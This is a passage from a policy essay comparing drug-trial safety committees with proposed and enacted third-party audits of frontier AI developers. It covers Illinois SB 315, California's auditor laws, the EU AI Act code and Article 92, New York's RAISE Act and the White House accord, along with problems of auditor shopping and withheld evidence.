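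These committees can also let a dangerous trial continue. In late 1999, the committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx saw that 79 patients on the drug had died or developed serious heart problems, against 41 on an older painkiller. It let the trial run to the end, partly because nobody could tell whether Vioxx was causing the problems or the older drug was preventing them. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

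The sponsor usually appoints and pays the committee's members, an arrangement similar to the one that failed in Gujarat, but the committee has other protections. Its members normally can't have a large financial stake in the result, and a written charter sets out when they will look at the data and often what result would lead them to recommend stopping. The rules need to be strict because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a committee looked five times and used the usual 5% test of significance each time, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference when there was none. Committees therefore often require much stronger evidence early in a trial.

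A developer could copy most of this. Before testing began, the developer and the evaluators would agree on a stopping rule, a threshold and a date for the recommendation. The evaluators would keep some of the hacking tasks secret and send the scores to the board's safety committee before the launch team saw them. If the evaluators recommended a delay and the developer launched anyway, the board would have to publish its reasons.

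Some parts of the drug-trial system would transfer badly to AI. A drug trial counts deaths in two similar groups, while a hacking test has no comparison group and its score depends on the testers' skill. The developer's engineers also need to see how a model behaves to fix it, so the results can't be kept from the company for long. Perhaps most importantly, drug companies have a strong reason to respect the committee because they can't sell a drug without a regulator's approval, and American AI developers need no such approval to release a model.

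### Whether evaluators should have a veto

A veto would let evaluators stop a launch themselves. One argument against giving them this power is that their tests aren't reliable enough. In May 2026, OpenAI still described standards for outside evaluation as emerging. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, five of which are dangerous. They correctly flag four of the five but also flag ten safe models. If they vetoed every model they flagged, they would block 14 models, ten of them by mistake.

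Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. If each mistake delayed a useful product by a month, ten months of delay might be justified to stop four models that could each help to kill thousands of people. The same delay would be hard to justify if the danger was that a model sometimes gave rude answers. Immature tests are also a poor reason to trust the developer's decision instead, because the developer relies on similar tests when it decides to launch. It would be more consistent to demand stronger evidence from both sides.

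Another objection is that the fifth dangerous model, which the evaluators missed, would reach the public with their approval. The developer could then say that it had followed the process, and its own staff might check less carefully because someone else had the final decision. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR told readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, which it could no longer say if it had a veto. It would also face more pressure from developers, who would have a much stronger reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

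The objection I find hardest to answer would be one about authority, if a private evaluator had the last word.

METR and Apollo are unelected, and their donors or clients have their own views about AI. If they blocked a product, neither the company nor the people who wanted to use it would have a right of appeal. A drug regulator can refuse a medicine because legislators gave it that power, and courts can review its decisions. A government could delegate a similar power to private evaluators, but it would need to supervise them and hear appeals.

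A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. If the evaluators found evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, they could delay its release for, say, 14 days. The board's safety committee would have to decide within that time whether to release it, and could release it early only by publishing its reasons. To discourage careless use, each evaluator might get one hold per model. A false alarm would delay a release by two weeks at most, and the developer would remain responsible for the decision. In the hacking example, two weeks wouldn't be long enough to repeat all four weeks of testing, but it would be enough to check how the outside team reached 55%.

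## Audits required by law

Outside evaluators work at AI companies by invitation, so a developer can reject a two-week hold or refuse to answer an awkward question about launch dates. But a developer can't cancel an audit required by law after a bad year. The criteria are set before the audit begins, and a company that makes false statements about its safety can be fined.

Suppose the company in the hacking example had publicly promised to keep testing until another week of work added less than two percentage points, but its testers stopped after one week. An invited evaluator who noticed could publish this unless the company redacted it. Under an audit law, the auditor would have to record a breach, and the state could seek a penalty even if the model had harmed nobody. But the auditor might not arrive until months after the launch.

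### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois passed the first American law that requires large AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

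Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. The audit checks whether a company has obeyed one section of the act. Despite the headline, the auditor doesn't have to test a model. The section requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

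The auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. An auditor could ask whether the head of safety had ever delayed a launch, and who set her bonus afterwards. The act's rules on whistleblowers are in a different section, so the auditor may not have to examine how the company treats employees who raise concerns.

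The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Anthropic presumably couldn't hire Goodfire, because Anthropic owns a small stake in it. Whether it could hire Accenture is less clear, since the act doesn't define "financial interest" and lawyers could argue about whether the two companies' joint business group counts. The act doesn't stop an auditor from also selling the developer advice, or limit how many years it can keep the same client.

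The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to see everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents a developer has published under the act. The developer can require auditors to read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions where it can do so safely. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

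A company that misses an audit, makes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so it may worry more about the published report than the fine. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

### California's auditors and New York's developers

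California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. It enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. An IVO must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. The company may pay the IVO market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

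A developer has some reason to hire an IVO voluntarily, because a court can consider the audit when hearing a claim that the developer's AI caused harm, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know the technology well, but including them also gives their employers a say in who is qualified to audit those companies.

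The other law sets stricter rules on independence. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from judging systems they helped to design or run, which would probably stop Goodfire from auditing the training runs it debugs. They also can't assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead.

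An earlier draft of the law would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job negotiations only during the audit, so auditors can still hope for a job there later. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

A developer could use a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit, but the Illinois requirement begins on the day California's criteria are due, and California's register may not open until a year later.

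New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification. An Illinois auditor can ask for the logs of a developer's tests, rather than just reading the developer's account of them as a New York official can.

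### The European code and the Commission's own power

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general models that pose systemic risks. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, are presumed to pose such risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing by their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, good security and a commitment to protect commercial secrets.

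This suits the hacking example better than the Illinois audit does, because outsiders test the model itself and might find the 55%. But a signatory can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A signatory can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that offered evaluators three days and a low fee might get no suitable applicants, and could then skip the test.

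Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. The developer doesn't choose the experts, and it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding access. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026, but it doesn't have to use them on any particular model.

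### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies can meet the external requirement by working with either an independent auditor or an independent evaluator, so a company could invite an evaluator to do a narrow study and never be audited against fixed criteria. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

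The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would require outside assessments nationwide. IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill in July 2026, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as "introduced", so it was a long way from becoming law. If it passed, Illinois could accept the federal audits in place of its own, provided they were at least as strict.

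An earlier federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also includes audits twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection would help an IVO publish a finding that a developer strongly disliked, but it would also lower H in the earlier formula for a careless IVO.

| Measure | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Independence rule | Who appoints and pays | What becomes public | Start |
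|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | No financial interest in each other; no payment by result | Developer | Summary and redacted report | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | AI risks, if someone hires the IVO | No operational or management dependence; no payment by result | Whoever hires the IVO | No audit report required | Criteria due by January 2028 |
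| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state AI law | Internal controls | No impairing ties, self-review or job talks during the audit | Usually the audited company | Auditor's registration details | January 2029 |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The model | Evaluators must be independent, external and qualified | Developer | Publication not generally required; reports go to the Commission | Code published July 2025 |
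| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general models | The model, for compliance or systemic risk | Commission may appoint independent experts | Commission | Publication not generally required | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | No compulsory outside check | None for auditors | Nobody | Developer's own documents | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Not fixed by law | Not fixed by law | In practice, the company | Not fixed by law | September 2026 |
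| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Very large developers | Whether they are reducing catastrophic risks | Commerce Department would license IVOs | Not settled | Not settled | Not in force |

### Choosing the most lenient verifier

A licence keeps out incompetent verifiers but doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of those that remain. Suppose a developer deserves to fail, and each of five licensed IVOs has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can try one after another without disclosing failures, its chance of eventually passing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if none of the five is corrupt. If one is known to be lenient, the developer can go to it first.

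Illinois makes this harder because a developer has to publish a redacted copy of a finished report even if it is damning. But the developer can still interview several auditors before hiring one, and replace a strict auditor the following year. The act also has no rule about dismissing an auditor before the report is ready. Illinois could, at little expense, copy the rule that American public companies must announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one.

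Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of verifier away from the developer. Verifiers would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the evidence and methods they need, and an independent committee would choose among the qualified bids, considering price only after competence and security. The developer could object to a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but not to a verifier's reputation for strictness. A compulsory pool would fund the work.

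None of the enacted American laws takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. They ban tying an auditor's pay to the result of the audit, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer in order to be hired again next year. In Gujarat, auditors reported much more honestly under rules that changed who chose them as well as how they were paid.

The proposal needs a licensing body, a fund, an arbitrator and someone to certify individual evaluators, and most of these institutions don't exist. Kalkar and colleagues also want a finding to apply only to the version the verifier assessed. According to a tracker they cite, developers release new models about every two months on average. If a committee took three months to choose the verifier, the model could be out of date before the work began.

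### When the developer withholds evidence

A developer that can't choose its auditor may still control what the auditor sees. Suppose an auditor has to check whether a developer followed 20 rules. The developer followed 12, broke three and refuses to hand over the records for the other five. If the report counts only the rules the auditor could check, the developer's compliance rate is 12 of 15, or 80%. If the developer also withholds the records of its three breaches, the reported rate rises to 12 of 12, or 100%.

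Kalkar and colleagues want reports to show separately what passed, what failed and what the verifier couldn't assess, and to allow "insufficient evidence" as a conclusion. Before testing begins, the verifier would list the evidence it needs, so that readers could see what was missing. If the developer objected to a request, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

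This works only if missing evidence has consequences. If companies are fined for failing an audit but not for a finding of "insufficient evidence", a company with something to hide will prefer that finding. A law could treat an audit as incomplete until the developer has supplied the evidence or persuaded the arbitrator that it can't.

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose material gaps in the evidence, but only to the audited company. In Illinois, an auditor has a right to the evidence but no arbitrator to turn to if the developer refuses to provide it. The attorney general could argue in court that an audit done without the necessary records doesn't satisfy the law, but the case might take years.

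Even public auditors examining public agencies have had this problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditor complete, credible and timely information.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is an early test of compulsory AI audits. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias and must publish a summary of the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found only 18.

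The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with an embarrassing result could decide that its recruiters had made the decisions and that the duty didn't apply. Outsiders couldn't distinguish exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

Illinois has a better design in this respect because computing power and revenue are much harder to reinterpret than a recruiter's judgement. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, so a missing audit report should be easy to notice.

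### Too few auditors and no settled standards

A legal duty to hire auditors could lower the quality of audits or draw the few qualified people away from testing models before release. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", but an auditing firm can meet part of that standard with experience hiring contractors who have the right expertise.

The shortage may be manageable at first because the law covers so few companies. If ten developers each needed ten auditors for three months, the work would equal 25 people working for a year. Much of it would also require more common skills than drawing out a model's hidden abilities does. For example, a careful accountant could check whether testers followed a stopping rule. For more technical questions, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or groups of firms that combine their expertise.

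The lack of standards is a more serious objection. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. Legislators partly acknowledged the problem in the final law, which requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". In Illinois, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same developer had "substantially complied".

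A supporter from the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, called the bill a good first step and compared it to the audits that businesses already rely on. The history of those audits gives both sides some support, because standards improved after audits became a legal requirement, but only following a scandal. American securities law began requiring companies to have their accounts audited in the 1930s, before the profession had formally adopted general auditing standards. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins didn't exist. Its auditors hadn't inspected the stock in its warehouses because that wasn't normal practice, and the profession made such checks standard the following year.

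Kalkar and colleagues suggest beginning with requirements that auditors can already check and adding others as reliable methods appear. Auditors also need to say how much they checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception. Illinois doesn't specify a level, so readers will need the methods section to tell whether the auditor examined the logs or accepted the developer's description of them.

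### Auditing a policy the developer wrote

An auditor in Illinois mostly checks whether a developer has kept its own promises. If the framework in the hacking example commits the company only to "assess cyber capabilities before deployment", the one-week test complies. If it commits the company to continue testing until the score stops rising, the same test is a breach that could cost up to $1 million. Specific promises therefore carry more legal risk, and developers' lawyers will probably recommend making fewer of them.

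Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause would have been legal in Illinois, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Supporters of the law can reply that the framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing and the risks of internal use, so a developer can't leave them out. Some developers have already published detailed promises, and a company that deleted them just before its first audit would have to explain why. OpenAI's framework requires it to use a model's strongest settings. If an auditor found that it hadn't, what is now a broken promise could become a violation of state law.

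Still, the act requires developers to describe their approach to each subject but doesn't say how good that approach has to be. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria where necessary, and to judge companies against industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. That would give private auditors more power over what counts as safe, so there is a strong reason for a public body to approve the standards. Illinois could start with a few minimum rules, such as requiring every framework to include a stopping rule for tests of dangerous abilities, so that a vague framework is no longer the safest one for a developer to publish.
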